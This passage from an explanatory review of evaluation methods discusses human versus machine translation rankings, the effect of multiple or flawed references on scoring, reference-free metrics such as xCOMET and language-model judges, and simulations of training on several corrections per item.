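The human translation came first for fluency and third for accuracy. Its average over the two was 83.9, the same as the best system's. Whether people or machines translate better therefore depends on how much the user values each quality. Readers need accuracy in a drug leaflet, for example, but may care more about fluency in a novel.

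The judges' care also affected the results. Popov and colleagues' professionals spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translated segment, compared with 34 seconds in the original campaign, and found about seven times as many errors. The original raters' error count, weighted by severity, was lower for the human translation than for any of the seven systems, but a similar count from the professionals placed the human translation third.

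These figures cover one human translation in one language pair and don't directly measure systems from 2026. In the more recent *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate English-to-Japanese translations from nine 2025 systems and a human translation. The human translation ranked third of ten when the raters saw three or four versions side by side, and fifth when they saw one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Algharb ranked above it in both cases.

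A score based on matching a reference cannot show that a system has done better than the reference. If a system correctly translates a phrase that the human translator misread, it loses marks. This matters more as systems improve, because a growing share of their differences from the reference will be improvements.

### More references, better references or none

Additional references are most useful when people give many good answers and rarely make mistakes, but they take a long time to produce. Bryant and Ng's annotators spent about 45 minutes on each essay, or nearly 38 hours on each full set of 50 essays, and the later sets added little.

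Extra references also make a test more likely to accept wrong answers. Suppose a fifth of experts give the same wrong answer, and the test accepts any answer that matches a reference. A system that gives this wrong answer is marked correct 20% of the time with one reference, 59% with four and 89% with ten. Extra references cover more good answers for the same reason. A tester could accept only answers that several references share, but would then reject many good but rare answers.

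Checking a few references carefully avoids some of this, and is the better use of money when the references contain many errors. It barely improves coverage, though, because even a flawless reference is only one of many good answers.

Scoring without references avoids both problems. Some networks estimate a translation's quality from the source text alone, and developers can ask a language model to judge it. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) say that scores using references usually agree better with human judgements when the references are good, but scores without them are less prone to bias when the references are poor. For most languages, they averaged the two kinds of score.

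Fluent text in the wrong language can get a high score from some metrics that don't use references, and nobody has established how reliable such metrics are for languages with little training data. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, Kocmi and colleagues relied only on character overlap with human references. They also warn that some developers train their systems to do well on the same automatic metrics used to evaluate them, with or without references, which can raise scores without improving the translations. They therefore treat human evaluation as the final ranking.

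Combining scores does not automatically correct for a bad reference. Kim and colleagues took the lower of two scores, one computed with the reference and one without. For xCOMET, this reduced failures on wrong names from 38% to 21%, but mostly by ignoring the reference, since the score without it was lower in 55 to 80% of segments. They recommend reporting the two scores side by side so that a large gap can prompt someone to check, although the gap was no better than chance at detecting wrong names.

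A reference is probably most useful to a judge who can also see the source and is free to disagree with the reference. Even then, the judge may trust the reference too much. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models acting as judges relied heavily on the reference and made little use of the source.

### Training on several answers per item

A model can be tested against several references even if its training data has only one answer for most items. Nakamura and colleagues trained their fingering models on 120 pieces with 159 fingerings, so most pieces had only one, and tested them on pieces with four to six. The best model matched at least one pianist on 85.5% of notes, because it could apply what it learned from one piece to similar passages in another.

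Choshen and Abend wanted to know whether training on more references would lead grammar correction systems to make more changes. No dataset with several corrections per sentence was large enough to retrain a system, so they simulated the effect by taking an existing system's 100 most probable corrections for each sentence and selecting the one that scored best against the references. As they increased the number of references from one to ten, the selected corrections changed more words. In a similar test on text simplification, a neural network left 50 sentences unchanged with one reference and 29 with eight.

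This is evidence about what the score favours, but no system learned from the additional references. The selection also used references for the test sentences, which a system in use would not have. The result applies most directly to training that rewards a model for matching a reference. In such training, a good answer that is missing from the references gets a low reward. For example, Deng and colleagues' similarity reward penalises a sound step that the expert did not take.

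Behaviour cloning can also favour leaving errors alone, even though it does not use such a reward. Suppose 30% of annotators would leave a phrase alone and 70% would correct it, split equally among ten corrections at 7% each. A clone that always returns the most probable answer leaves the phrase alone, although most annotators would have changed it. Collecting more answers per sentence would not change that result, but it would let a developer see that most annotators thought the phrase needed correcting.

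A direct experiment would keep the amount of human work fixed. It could train one model on one correction for each of 10,000 sentences and another on five corrections for each of 2,000, then test both on new sentences that each have several references. The first training set would cover more kinds of error, while the second would show more of the ways people correct each error.
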